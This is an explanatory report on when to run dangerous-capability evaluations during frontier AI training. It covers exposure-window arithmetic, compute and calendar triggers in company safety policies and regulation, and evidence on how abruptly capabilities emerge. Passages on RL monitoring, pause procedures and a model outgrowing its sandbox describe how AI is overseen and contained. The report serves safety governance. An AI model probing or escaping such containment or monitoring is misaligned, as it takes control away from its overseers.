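# How often to evaluate checkpoints during a frontier AI training run

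## Checkpoints, evaluations and the time between them

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. The developer starts with a network whose parameters (its adjustable numbers, also known as weights) are random, feeds it text, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts the text better. For a frontier model, one near the limit of what anyone can build, this occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Some of the abilities the model gains along the way, such as breaking into computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon, could do serious harm, so developers test for them. A developer that tests only the finished model does not know what the half-finished one could already do. But a thorough test can take days and ties up chips and experts, so the developer cannot run one every hour. It has to choose when to test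 during the run, and that choice determines how long a dangerous capability can exist before anyone acts on it.

### Steps, checkpoints and stages

In each step of a training run, the chips process one batch of text and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the prediction error. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives unusually full figures for a run of moderate size. The team's largest model, with about 375 billion parameters, went through 450,000 steps of roughly 34 million tokens each, or 15.1 trillion tokens, before the later stages began.

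A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment, often together with the optimizer state (the running averages that the training algorithm needs to resume where it stopped). Developers save checkpoints mainly so that they can recover when hardware fails, or go back to an older copy if the prediction error jumps. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps. The team went back further than the latest copy forty times during the first stage of the largest model's training, once by 4,217 steps.

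The team never tests most of these copies. It deletes older ones to free storage and usually keeps one per 5,000 steps for evaluation, leaving about 90 candidates from some 1,800 saves. A kept checkpoint is only a file, and to evaluate it someone has to load it onto chips, give it tasks and score the answers. A company that says it checkpoints its model every half hour has therefore not disclosed how often it tests the model.

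The type of training also changes during the run. Pretraining comes first and uses most of the compute. In this stage, the model learns to predict text from web pages, code and books. Next comes a shorter stage on carefully chosen data, which many developers call mid-training. In *K2-Horizon*, this stage used about 1.9 trillion tokens and included more long documents, reasoning and records of AI agents at work. The Allen Institute's *Olmo 3* (2025) devotes an even larger share of its tokens to pretraining, with up to 5.9 trillion for pretraining, 100 billion for mid-training, and another 50 or 100 billion to teach the model to handle long texts. Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts tasks, a checking program scores the results, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Developers usually combine this with further training on worked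 demonstrations.

The same amount of training text brings larger gains in some of these stages than in others. *How2Everything* (2026) ran one benchmark, on writing how-to procedures, over successive checkpoints of OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model. The score rose from 8.8 to 10.4 over the last fifth of pretraining, then reached 22.3 after mid-training and 27.4 after the final stages. This is one small model and a harmless skill, so the results are weak evidence about when a frontier model would learn to attack a network. They do show that spacing tests evenly by tokens can put very few of them in the stretch where the score changes most.

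### What a test can establish

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when someone makes a serious effort to get its best performance. This effort, called elicitation, can involve better prompts, software tools for the model to use, extra training on similar tasks, or taking the best of many attempts.

A light evaluation is an automated test small enough to run on many checkpoints, such as a few hundred questions with known answers. A full evaluation adds strong elicitation, long tasks in which the model acts as an agent on a computer, and expert review. As the law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes it, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes a similar distinction between lighter tests at trigger points during development and a complete assessment before release.

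*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, points out that an evaluation can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. This problem is worse in the middle of a run. A pretraining checkpoint continues text, and it may fail a task only because it has not yet been trained to follow instructions. A low score from a light test of an early checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, although a high score is good evidence that the capability is there.

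An evaluation score leads to action when it reaches a threshold, the level of a capability at which a developer or a rule requires extra safeguards, such as tighter security around the weights. The threshold must be set before the result comes in. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes this point about the European code, whose risk tiers must be measurable and defined in advance so that a company cannot adjust its tolerance when a release is at stake. A threshold also defines the date when a model acquires the capability. That date is partly a convention, since most abilities improve gradually, but it gives developers a specific event to detect when they schedule evaluations.

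Developers can space their tests by the calendar, by tokens or by effective compute. Effective compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, adjusted for better algorithms and data so that equal values mean roughly equal expected performance. If a new training recipe reaches the old recipe's results with half the operations, 10²⁵ operations under the new recipe count as 2 × 10²⁵ under the old one. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* quotes a version of the European code that gives every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute as an example of a testing milestone. Within a run, effective compute grows in proportion to raw compute as long as the recipe stays the same. If the data or training method changes, someone has to estimate the new adjustment.

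### The exposure window

Suppose a model crosses a threshold in the middle of a run, with no visible sign. Some time later, the developer saves the next checkpoint it intends to test. The test takes time, and then people have to read the result, decide what to do and do it. The exposure window is the whole period from the crossing to the action.

Three quantities set its length. The evaluation interval, T, is the time between two checkpoints that the developer tests for the same capability. (The copies saved in between do not count.) The evaluation lag, L, runs from saving a checkpoint to having a result that someone can act on, and the reaction time, R, from the result to the action. If the crossing comes x days after the last tested checkpoint, the next one is T − x days away, and the window is

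(T − x) + L + R.

The window is longest, at nearly T + L + R, when the crossing comes just after a tested checkpoint and x is close to zero. If the crossing is equally likely at any moment in the interval, the average wait for the next tested checkpoint is T/2, and the average window is T/2 + L + R.

A developer might test a checkpoint every 10 days, with 4 days to get a result and 1 day to act on it. If the model crosses the threshold on day 32, the developer saves the next checkpoint for testing on day 40, gets the result on day 44 and tightens security on day 45. By then the model has had the capability for 13 days. Under this schedule, the delay can be as long as 15 days and averages 10.

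| Schedule | T | L | R | Longest window | Average window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 days | 4 days | 1 day | 15 days | 10 days |
| Twice as many tests | 5 days | 4 days | 1 day | 10 days | 7.5 days |
| Results in half the time | 10 days | 2 days | 1 day | 13 days | 8 days |
| Both changes | 5 days | 2 days | 1 day | 8 days | 5.5 days |

Shortening the lag by one day reduces average exposure as much as shortening the interval between tests by two days. In the worst case, a day off either one reduces exposure by the same amount. More frequent testing cannot reduce exposure below the sum of the lag and the reaction time. With a 4-day lag and a 1-day reaction, even a test at every step would leave 5 days of exposure.

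The formula relies on assumptions that real runs will not always meet. It assumes that the test detects the capability the first time, but each miss adds another full interval to the lag. It also assumes that evaluations do not queue. If results take 12 days and checkpoints arrive every 10, the developer needs enough chips and staff to run two evaluations at once, or the lag will grow over the run. The average also assumes that the crossing is equally likely at any point in the interval, which is doubtful when a new stage with new data begins halfway through. The worst case does not depend on that last assumption, so it is safer to plan with.

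Training normally continues during the lag and the reaction, unless the developer pauses it to wait for the result. The model in training is therefore usually more capable than the tested copy by the time anyone acts.

### Why an unreleased checkpoint matters

The time between evaluations matters mainly if a model can do harm before its release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that this can happen through internal use or theft, and calls for earlier tests of dangerous capabilities.

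Companies give their best models to their own staff for weeks or months before releasing them, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber offence abilities that was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Anthropic assessed the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) before that internal deployment. This example is relevant mostly to checkpoints from late in a run, because few employees have much use for a pretraining checkpoint that cannot yet follow instructions.

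Theft is a different matter, because a thief can finish the training. A checkpoint stolen late in pretraining is already the product of most of the compute, and the remaining stages are cheaper. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes unreleased models as tempting targets for foreign adversaries, with the cost of a frontier run approaching $1 billion. Routine backups also create more copies to protect. The K2 Team, which planned to publish its weights, automatically uploaded completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage. A developer with secret weights also needs backups, and it decides how to guard them based on what it believes the model can do, a belief that is out of date during an exposure window.

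Things can also go wrong during training itself, even if no employee uses the model and nobody steals it, because in reinforcement learning the model takes actions. *K2-Horizon* describes environments that include a search engine, a simulated user and a sandbox, which is an isolated computer where the model can run programs. The developer designs the sandbox to contain the model it expects to have. If the model has become better at finding software flaws than the developer expected, it is already taking actions, many thousands of times over, in an environment that wasn't designed to contain it.

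The proposal to test models during training goes back at least to 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper on safety standards by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, said developers should assess their models for dangerous capabilities "during and immediately after training". A footnote explains what a checkpoint is and suggests that it "may be sensible" to require assessments partway through training, because a capability that emerges mid-run might otherwise spread or grow more dangerous as training continues. The footnote doesn't specify how often to assess. For models already in use, the paper suggests a lightweight reassessment about every three months, but an entire training run lasts about that long.

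### A hypothetical run

Whether 10 days is a long interval depends on the run, so it helps to fix one. Consider a model with 2 trillion parameters in all, of which 200 billion are active. The difference arises because most large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the network. The developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic at six operations per active parameter per token, about two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction:

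6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

The run lasts 100 days at a constant rate of 400 billion tokens, or 1% of the training, per day. The 100 days cover pretraining and the high-quality-data stage but not reinforcement learning, which is additional. The developer uses about 14,000 accelerators (specialised chips) at $2.50 an hour each, or roughly $840,000 a day and $84 million in total.

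These numbers are plausible for 2026. Among models with public weights, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one with 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters, and the model card for *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active. The hypothetical model is similar in total size but uses more computation per token. The closest model with published figures is Llama 4 Behemoth. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives it 288 billion active and nearly 2 trillion total parameters, and reports 390 trillion operations per second from each chip, close to the 397 trillion or so that the hypothetical run needs. The assumed rental price is a little low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) takes its $2.74 figure from an index of actual deals for Nvidia's H100 chip in mid-October, when the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74, the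 daily bill would be about $920,000.

For this run, the average window of 10 days in the earlier example covers a tenth of the training, or 4 trillion tokens and $8.4 million of computing. The 5 days of lag and reaction alone take up 5% of the run. A larger cluster would raise that share. With the 32,000 chips Meta used to train Behemoth, the hypothetical run would finish in about 44 days, but a 4-day test would still take 4 days, so the same lag and reaction would take up about 11% of the run. A developer who buys more chips to finish sooner therefore lets the model change more while each result is pending, unless the evaluations speed up as well.

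## What companies and regulators require about timing

The first companies to write rules on when to test a model required a new test once effective compute had grown by a set multiple or a set number of months had passed. Between 2024 and 2026, the leading companies moved towards wording that leaves more of the timing to their own judgement, and European regulators chose a similar approach.

### The original multiples

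Anthropic published the earliest of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. The company promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months. The three-month rule was meant to catch improvements that use little compute, such as further training on demonstrations or better software tools. A late test could undermine the policy because, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, Anthropic had also committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger.

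In December 2023, OpenAI released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, in which it said it would test whenever effective compute had more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, released in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model.

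Compute multiples make sense because a model's general performance tends to improve by similar amounts each time compute grows by the same factor. They also give reasonable evaluation dates when a developer compares one generation of models with the next. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, a twofold increase takes about 3.8 months, a fourfold increase 7.6 months and a sixfold increase 9.8 months. A three-month calendar rule would require an evaluation sooner than any of these multiples.

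### What a multiple means inside one run

Within a single run, cumulative compute grows from zero at a constant rate, so each trigger comes much later than the one before. Suppose a fourfold trigger falls on day 25 of the hypothetical 100-day run, when the chips have done 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The next one falls at 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, on day 100, so no test is due for three quarters of the run, or 30 trillion tokens.

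After a trigger on day d, a rule with multiple k next applies on day kd. In a run of D days, the longest possible stretch without a test after the first trigger is therefore

D × (1 − 1/k).

The table shows the worst case for each rule, in which a trigger falls on the last day. The exposure windows use the earlier assumptions of four days to get a result and one day to act.

| Rule | Last few trigger days | Longest stretch without a test | Longest exposure window |
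|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 12.5, 25, 50, 100 | 50 days | 55 days |
| 4x | 6.25, 25, 100 | 75 days | 80 days |
| 6x | 2.8, 16.7, 100 | 83 days | 88 days |

A smaller multiple helps, but it's an inefficient way to get frequent tests late in the run. Keeping the last gap to 10 days would require a multiple of about 1.11, and the developer would have to run about 44 tests between day 1 and day 100, compared with ten if it tested every 10 days.

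The date of the first trigger depends on the last model the developer tested. In the example with a trigger on day 25, the earlier model used 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of the new run's total. Successive models can be much closer in compute. If the last one used 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, the new run ends at three times that figure, so the twofold rule calls for one test during training, on day 67, and the fourfold and sixfold rules call for none.

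These dates also depend on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If the new training recipe is twice as efficient as the old one, the fourfold trigger moves from day 25 to day 12.5, and the next one moves to day 50. The one after that would fall on day 200, after the run ends, so the second half of the run has no test. A developer that underestimates its own improvements will unknowingly test later than its rule intends.

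### When a calendar backstop helps

A calendar backstop sets a maximum time between tests, regardless of compute. It requires a test between triggers only if the gap between them is longer than that maximum. Three months, or about 91 days, is too long to have this effect in the hypothetical run. After a test on day 25, the backstop would next require one on day 116, when training has already finished. A three-month backstop would require a test between triggers only if the run lasted more than 182 days under the twofold rule, 121 days under the fourfold rule or 109 days under the sixfold rule.

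With a 14-day backstop, after the trigger on day 25 the developer would test on days 39, 53, 67, 81 and 95, and again at the end. The longest stretch without a test would fall from 75 days to 14.

A three-month testing interval can still be useful if the clock started before the run. A developer that last tested a model 60 days before training began would have to test again on day 31 of the run, even if the run reached no compute trigger. Calendar rules also matter after pretraining, when compute hardly grows. In the Olmo 3 recipe, mid-training can add less than 2% to the token count, yet the same stage more than doubled the older OLMo 2's score for writing how-to instructions. Effective compute includes such gains only after someone has measured them, and by then the developer has already run some kind of test.

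### Safety buffers

A long gap between tests is less dangerous if the developer sets its warning level well below the real threshold. Anthropic's first policy required tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and added a sixfold buffer. The company was supposed to design its tests so that a model just short of the warning level would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

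In the hypothetical run, suppose the checkpoint from day 25 falls just short of the warning level. If the buffer is sixfold, the model would reach the threshold on day 150, and the test on day 100 is early enough. If the buffer is only twofold, the model reaches the threshold on day 50. The developer doesn't save the next checkpoint for testing until day 100, gets the result on day 104 and acts on day 105, 55 days after the model reached the threshold.

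Anthropic could not show that its buffer was wide enough. In an October 2024 review, posted on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold distance. It could not make confident predictions of this kind with its techniques, so it relied on observations and rough forecasts. It considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. Improvement might not be smooth, however. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

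Google DeepMind now relies on a safety buffer instead of a fixed testing interval. Its 2024 framework already included early warning evaluations, which are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a dangerous level. In February 2025 the company removed the sixfold and three-month intervals and said it would test its most powerful models regularly. It said it might test more often or change the alert level if progress became too fast for the buffer.

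This is a sensible way to think about the interval, since a wide buffer and slow progress allow longer gaps. But outsiders can't check whether a company evaluates "regularly" enough unless it also says how wide it believes the buffer is. If a checkpoint from day d just misses the alert level, and the threshold lies at b times the compute used so far, the model will reach the threshold after another (b − 1) × d days. The interval, evaluation lag and reaction time must together fit into that period. If the lag and reaction time total 5 days, a twofold buffer on day 25 leaves 20 of the 25 available days for the interval, while a buffer of 1.2 on day 50 leaves 5 of 10.

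### How Anthropic and OpenAI moved away from fixed intervals

Anthropic kept its three-month rule for about a year. It finished one round of evaluations three days late and explained that its staff had used the time to improve elicitation. Version 2.0 of the policy, effective October 15, 2024, extended the interval to six months so that evaluators would not have to rush. It kept the fourfold increase as one sign that a new model differed enough from the last to need a comprehensive assessment. Six months is almost twice the length of the hypothetical run, so the new interval could require a test during the run only if it had started well before training did.

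Anthropic then rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026. It now publishes Risk Reports, which consider capabilities, threats and safeguards together, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its safety work. The section on scope and timing in version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, is about the Risk Reports, and a deadline for a report does not by itself require a test at any particular point in a training run.

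Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low and leaves open how they make it. It acknowledges the drawback that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment.

OpenAI removed its twofold compute rule in April 2025, when it published version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. The new version concentrates on systems OpenAI plans to deploy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes its two capability levels. At the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards before deployment and appropriate security during development. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI can meet that second requirement on time only if it discovers a Critical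 capability during development, but version 2 sets no compute multiple at which it must evaluate the model.

### The European code and California's law

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies do not have to sign it, but signing is one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, signatories run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, or the people and tools that the model can reach, and they must describe and justify them in their safety framework. They must complete the full assessment before they place the model on the market.

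The two- to fourfold example that Inference Magazine quoted came from an earlier version of the code, and the final version leaves the number to the developer. Someone planning the hypothetical run could propose a light test every 10 days, or one at the start of each new training stage, and would have to defend either choice. A developer could also propose a fourfold trigger, but the arithmetic above would give a regulator good reason to reject it unless the developer could show that its buffer was wide enough.

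OpenAI promises little about timing in its response to the European code. On May 28, OpenAI (2026) announced a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the code and California's law, while keeping the Preparedness Framework for its own, sometimes stricter, practices. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, risk assessment "may take place" during development, and the company may run lighter evaluations "from time to time" at suitable trigger points. Its two examples of trigger points are the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. Neither example specifies a date or an amount of compute within a training run.

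The firm commitments in that framework apply later in a model's lifecycle. Before deployment, every model the framework covers goes through a set of automated evaluations, and OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do. Every six months, the company decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

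California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. It also makes a company's own promises enforceable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. The risk of a fine may discourage precise commitments. A company that promises a test every three months has clearly missed its deadline if it finishes three days late, and it could avoid setting a deadline by promising tests "from time to time" instead.

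### Rules for reinforcement learning in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI began to write stricter rules for reinforcement learning. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) gives two reasons: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

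OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging concerning activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

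These monitoring times are far shorter than the four-day lag and one-day reaction in the hypothetical run. Monitoring can catch a model that attacks a system during training, but it cannot establish whether a model that has behaved well so far could carry out an attack for a thief who stole the weights. A developer still needs capability evaluations for that, and has to decide separately when to run them.

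On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines that would also require a formal decision. Under them, a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls the guidelines an early version and was still working on a framework to formalise them.

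*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing a training run's safety case and pausing runs. A member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. A new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a newly found security flaw, must immediately trigger a plan to pause all affected runs.

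Requiring developers to get a safety case approved before continuing training could be much stronger than a promise to test from time to time. Its effect on timing depends on how often they need approval. One approval could cover months of training if "continuing" refers only to restarting after a pause, while approvals that lasted 10 days would require fresh evidence every 10 days. Anyone judging such a safety case should check whether it has an expiry date, in days or in compute, and how old the checkpoint behind the evidence is.

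### How outside reviewers grade the policies

By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies. METR found that all of them except Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA addressed how often to evaluate. The nine companies' commitments ranged from fixed intervals to general statements of intent.

Stelling and colleagues graded the same twelve companies' policies more strictly in December 2025. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The criteria for treating risks cover continuous monitoring, including comparing results with thresholds set in advance.

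The median overall score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54% overall. It would also have scored 54% for risk treatment, where the median was 21%. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may test more often than its policy requires. They also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's 2026 framework.

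The study's main criticism of wording applies to timing. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do or check later whether it kept its word. The reviewers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company had good reason to revise a commitment or was backing away from it.

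Flexible triggers have a more basic problem when they depend on noticing a jump in capability, because the evaluation is often what would reveal the jump. During pretraining the model may have no users, so a new ability to attack networks could go unnoticed and never trigger an evaluation.

Evidence that takes fewer resources to collect can partly solve this problem. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model reaches a threshold. But the problem returns unless someone collects this evidence on a fixed schedule.

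### The case for flexible triggers

Anthropic's three-day delay is a good argument for some flexibility. Under a three-month interval, a three-day delay adds three days to the exposure window, while a missed capability adds another 91 days. The delay is therefore worthwhile if the extra work raises the chance of detecting a dangerous capability by more than about 3.3 percentage points (3 divided by 91), and better elicitation could easily do that. The same delay is harder to justify under a 10-day interval, because it would have to raise the chance of detection by 30 percentage points.

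Fixed rules can also schedule tests at the wrong times. A rule based on compute multiples may require several evaluations in the first weeks, when the model can barely write a coherent paragraph, and none when the developer switches to data full of code and agent tasks. A developer that can choose its triggers can test just before and after that switch, and can also respond to surprises. OpenAI tightened its rules in August 2026 because of an incident and early evidence about one model. On August 7, the day it determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, it added a requirement to monitor all use of that model with tools.

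These are good reasons to test early when events call for it and to allow a short, documented delay when evaluators need one, but much weaker reasons to have no maximum interval between tests. A developer could promise a light evaluation at least every 10 days of training, with additional ones whenever the data or training method changes, and use the results to decide when to run a full evaluation. An outsider could check that promise against the dates of the tested checkpoints, and the developer would test for jumps in capability even if it hadn't noticed signs of one.

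## Estimating how fast a capability can appear

Whether a light test every 10 days is enough depends on how long a dangerous capability takes to develop. If a model gradually learns to break into networks over 40 days, the developer will see the score rise over about four tests. If the model learns this in an afternoon, the score will jump from near zero to its full level between one test and the next.

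The transition width, w, is the amount of training over which a capability goes from nearly absent to reliably present. Someone has to attach numbers to those two levels, for example success on 10% and on 50% of attempts at a task. If the transition is equally likely to start at any moment, the chance that it starts and finishes between two tested checkpoints is

1 − w/T,

where T is the evaluation interval. (If w is longer than T, the chance is zero.) With tests 10 days apart, a one-day transition has a 90% chance of falling entirely between two of them, and a five-day transition has a 50% chance.

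Experiments usually give only an upper limit on w, because researchers can test only saved checkpoints. If an ability is absent from one checkpoint and present in the next, it may have developed over the whole interval between them or only a small part of it.

### Early measurements of sudden change

The best-documented sudden change in language models is the formation of induction heads early in pretraining. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked it in 34 models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Attention heads are parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to repeat whatever followed it. If a text has already mentioned Ada Lovelace, the next "Ada" makes "Lovelace" more likely.

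The researchers measured how much the models gained from earlier text by comparing the prediction error on the 500th token of a passage with the error on the 50th. Before 2.5 billion tokens of training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats, a unit of prediction error. By 5 billion tokens it was about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed over the same period, which was roughly 1% of a large model's training run at the time. The timing is less certain for the large models, because the researchers had only 15 checkpoints from each.

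Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found a similarly narrow change in BERT, a model that learns to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Between steps 20,000 and 30,000 of a planned million, BERT's prediction error fell steeply in all three runs. Some attention heads first began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, and then the model's scores on a grammar test rose. When the researchers suppressed the change in the attention heads, the scores did not rise. At 256 sequences of 512 tokens per step, those 10,000 steps come to about 1.3 billion tokens, or 1% of the planned run.

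Grokking sounds more alarming than either of these, but it may be much slower. The term comes from *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which trained a tiny network on division in modular arithmetic. The network got nearly all its training examples right in under 1,000 steps. It could solve very few new examples until step 100,000, and came close to a perfect score only near step 1,000,000. That rise looks steep on a logarithmic time axis, but it could have taken up to 90% of the training steps, so the ability appeared late but not necessarily fast. The network also saw the same small dataset repeatedly, whereas a frontier model sees most of its pretraining text about once.

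### Evidence from open checkpoints

Since then, developers of open models have published long series of checkpoints that anyone can test. Pythia, a family of small models, has 154 per run. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested five Pythia models on repeated random sequences, which a model can predict only by copying. After 1.07 billion tokens of training, repetition improved their predictions by 0.022 nats. By the next checkpoint tested, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the improvement was 9.7 nats. The change therefore took at most about 1 billion tokens, or 0.3% of Pythia's 300-billion-token run.

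Howe also found copying in two generations of OLMo, the Allen Institute's open models, but their published checkpoints are further apart. The ability appeared between 8 and 12 billion tokens in the first generation and between 1 and 21 billion in the second. These wider ranges are not evidence that OLMo learned more slowly.

Copying always appears early in training, but *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence about later abilities. The study tested Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs at each size, on abilities such as continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence received something. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, which were 1,000 steps (0.7% of the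 run) apart. In some runs the jump came well into training.

The researchers also copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after a jump into the checkpoint before it, which recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier model already had nearly everything it needed for the ability, so someone who steals a checkpoint that has just failed a test may need very little further training to get it.

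Widely spaced checkpoints can leave it almost unknown how long a capability took to appear. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested six checkpoints of OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model for a small skill, withholding a label when every label in the prompt appears only once. The model wrongly gave a label on 60% of such prompts at 315 billion tokens and on 13% at 839 billion. The change could have taken the whole interval, which is 13% of the 4-trillion-token run, or a tiny fraction of it.

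| Study | What changed | Width in tokens | Share of the run | Same share of a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Induction heads | About 2.5 billion | About 1% | 1 day |
| Chen and colleagues | Grammar in BERT | About 1.3 billion | 1% | 1 day |
| Howe | Copying in Pythia | At most 1 billion | At most 0.3% | At most 8 hours |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Single test items in Pythia | At most 2.1 billion | At most 0.7% | At most 17 hours |
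| *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* | Withholding a label | At most 524 billion | At most 13% | At most 13 days |
| Power and colleagues | Modular division | Not comparable | Up to 90% | Up to 90 days |

The last column assumes that a transition takes the same share of a long run as of a short one. If it instead takes the same number of tokens, it will end far sooner. The hypothetical run processes 400 billion tokens a day, so a transition of 2.5 billion tokens would take 9 minutes. The token count is probably the better guide for induction heads, since they formed in the same window in models of many sizes. There is little evidence either way for harder abilities, which appear later.

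With either conversion, a simple skill can go from absent to present well within a 10-day interval. But these skills, such as copying a repeated string, are too elementary to serve as safety thresholds, and the models that learned them are far smaller than the hypothetical one.

### Why broad abilities usually take longer

A benchmark averages over many questions, and a model doesn't learn to answer them all at once. Baherwani and colleagues found that even different examples of the same copying task became solvable at different times. Suppose a test has 300 questions, and a model learns each one instantly, at times spread evenly over 30 days. The score will rise by about 33 percentage points every 10 days with no visible jump, and the length of the transition will depend only on how spread out those times are.

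Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, found this kind of staggering in OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. For groups of training texts, they compared when the model's error settled at a low level with when it began to answer related test questions correctly. The correct answers came later, after a delay that varied between groups, and the model did not improve on everything at once. It had to memorise more text before it improved at mathematics and coding than before it improved at commonsense questions.

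The sharp rises in their charts for individual groups are weak evidence of sudden learning. The researchers grouped test questions by the date from which the model consistently answered them correctly, so each group's accuracy was bound to reach its maximum on that date. They also had only ten evenly spaced checkpoints, about as sparse as a test every 10 days in the hypothetical run.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports more closely spaced tests of larger models. The models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, with tests every 43 billion tokens. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, including the multiple-choice exam MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K, the models did no better than chance until their prediction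 error had fallen to about 2.2. After that, their scores climbed gradually.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the same result as an abrupt improvement. Only the start was abrupt, and scores then rose gradually, which matters for scheduling tests. The scores give no warning while they are flat, but once they begin to rise, the developer may have time for several more tests before the model is very good at the task.

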